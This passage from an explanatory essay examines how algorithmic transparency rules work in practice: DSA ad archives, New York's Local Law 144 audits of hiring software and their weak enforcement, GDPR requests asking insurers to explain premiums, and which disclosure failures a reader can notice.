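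Under Article 26, platforms still decide which parameters are the main ones. A notice that mentions only football would be hard to defend, but a user would be no better able to detect the omission than in 2018. Article 39 lets outsiders do some of the checking. It requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of their advertisements, including which groups an advertiser targeted or excluded. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X 120 million euros, partly because of failings in its archive. Researchers can use an archive to find out that a lender targeted people interested in debt relief, but not why a particular user saw the advertisement.

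### Hiring software in New York

Researchers could read Facebook's notices, but others who looked for the disclosures required by Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, found hardly any. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

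In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit (4.6%) and 13 had posted a notice (3.3%).

Those 95% of employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters give the software's score and the CV equal weight is exempt. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to publish their reasoning, so neither a student nor a job applicant can tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

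The audits that employers did publish may not be typical either. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, the rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination described earlier. Perhaps the tools were fair, or perhaps employers with worse results decided the law did not apply to them or stopped using the tools. The students also found the documents hard to locate and use.

In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the new audits or knew them well. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing system, partly because it didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. The sample is small, but the interviews help explain the students' results from the perspective of people close to the audits.

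In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied on complaints but had received only two about hiring tools in two years. This reliance was a mistake, because candidates who have never received a notice don't know there is anything to complain about. Those who did suspect something could have trouble reporting it, since the city's telephone service misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject.

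Even if an employer complied fully, a rejected candidate would not learn why they were rejected. The audit contains average results for groups, and the notice describes what the tool assesses. Neither includes the candidate's own score or what lowered it. With such a notice, Kyle Behm, whom several employers turned down after personality tests, would have known beforehand that he would be tested and what the test was meant to measure. That could have helped him object earlier, but he would still have had to learn from a friend that he had scored "red".

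### Asking an insurer about its price

In all these cases, the organisation chose what to publish or followed a list of required contents. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when customers request information themselves. Volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden wrote to 26 insurance companies, citing their right under the GDPR to meaningful information, and asked how the companies set their premiums.

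An earlier study by some of the same researchers had covered seven companies that together held at least 90% of the Swedish home insurance market. In response to the same request, some insurers listed kinds of data, some gave examples, and some described the logic of their pricing or discussed the legal basis for using the data. The larger study again found shortcomings and omissions.

A list of data can be true but of little use. Suppose a customer's premium has risen from 200 to 260 euros, and the insurer replies that it considers the address, the age of the building and past claims. The customer learns that these factors matter, but not whether the increase came from the burst pipe they reported last year, from burglaries nearby, or from a general price rise, so they can't decide whether to dispute the claim record or look for another insurer. "Your claim in March added 45 euros, and a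 general increase added 15" would tell them the cause and be shorter than many such lists.

Dexe and colleagues suggest that some of the variation may come from differences between the law's language versions. The Dutch text of the GDPR, for instance, describes the information owed about the logic as "useful", while the Polish word is closer to "important". A list of pricing factors is arguably important but not very useful. Insurers could also doubt whether setting a premium counted as an automated decision covered by this right. The volunteers wrote before the Court of Justice's rulings on credit scores, so insurers might give fuller answers today. The requests also show only what the companies wrote, not how well customers understood it.

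### Which failures a reader can notice

The person affected is no better informed when a disclosure is left out, is false, or is true but doesn't answer their question. Who is able to notice the problem depends on which of these happened.

| What went wrong | Example | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation disclosed nothing | An employer posts no audit of its hiring software | An inspector who can find out what software the employer uses |
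| It disclosed something untrue | A credit agency describes a calculation it did not use | Someone with access to the real calculation |
| It disclosed something true that didn't answer the question | An insurer lists kinds of data when a customer asks why the price rose | Usually the customer |

A comprehension test is most useful for the insurer's list. If researchers gave the letter to 100 customers and asked why the premium had risen, they would find that nobody could say. The test would miss a false explanation, as described earlier, and researchers couldn't run it if an employer had published nothing.

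Facebook's football notice shows that the boundaries are not always clear. It was incomplete rather than false, but unlike the insurer's list, it looked like an answer, so the reader had no reason to ask again. Testers would catch the omission only if they knew what the advertiser had chosen and asked readers whether the notice could have left anything out. A borrower who sees a good SCHUFA score may also not realise that their bank used an older one. The bank can easily correct this by stating in its refusal letter which score it used, whereas SCHUFA may not know what the bank decided.

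Companies also have different incentives to correct these failures. Customers who get a useless answer may complain, which takes the company time to handle, and vzbv can collect their complaints, but almost nobody complains to an employer that publishes no audit. Complaint counts are therefore a poor guide to where transparency is worst. New York's agency received two complaints in two years, while SCHUFA gave people much more to dispute because it had published its entire list of criteria.
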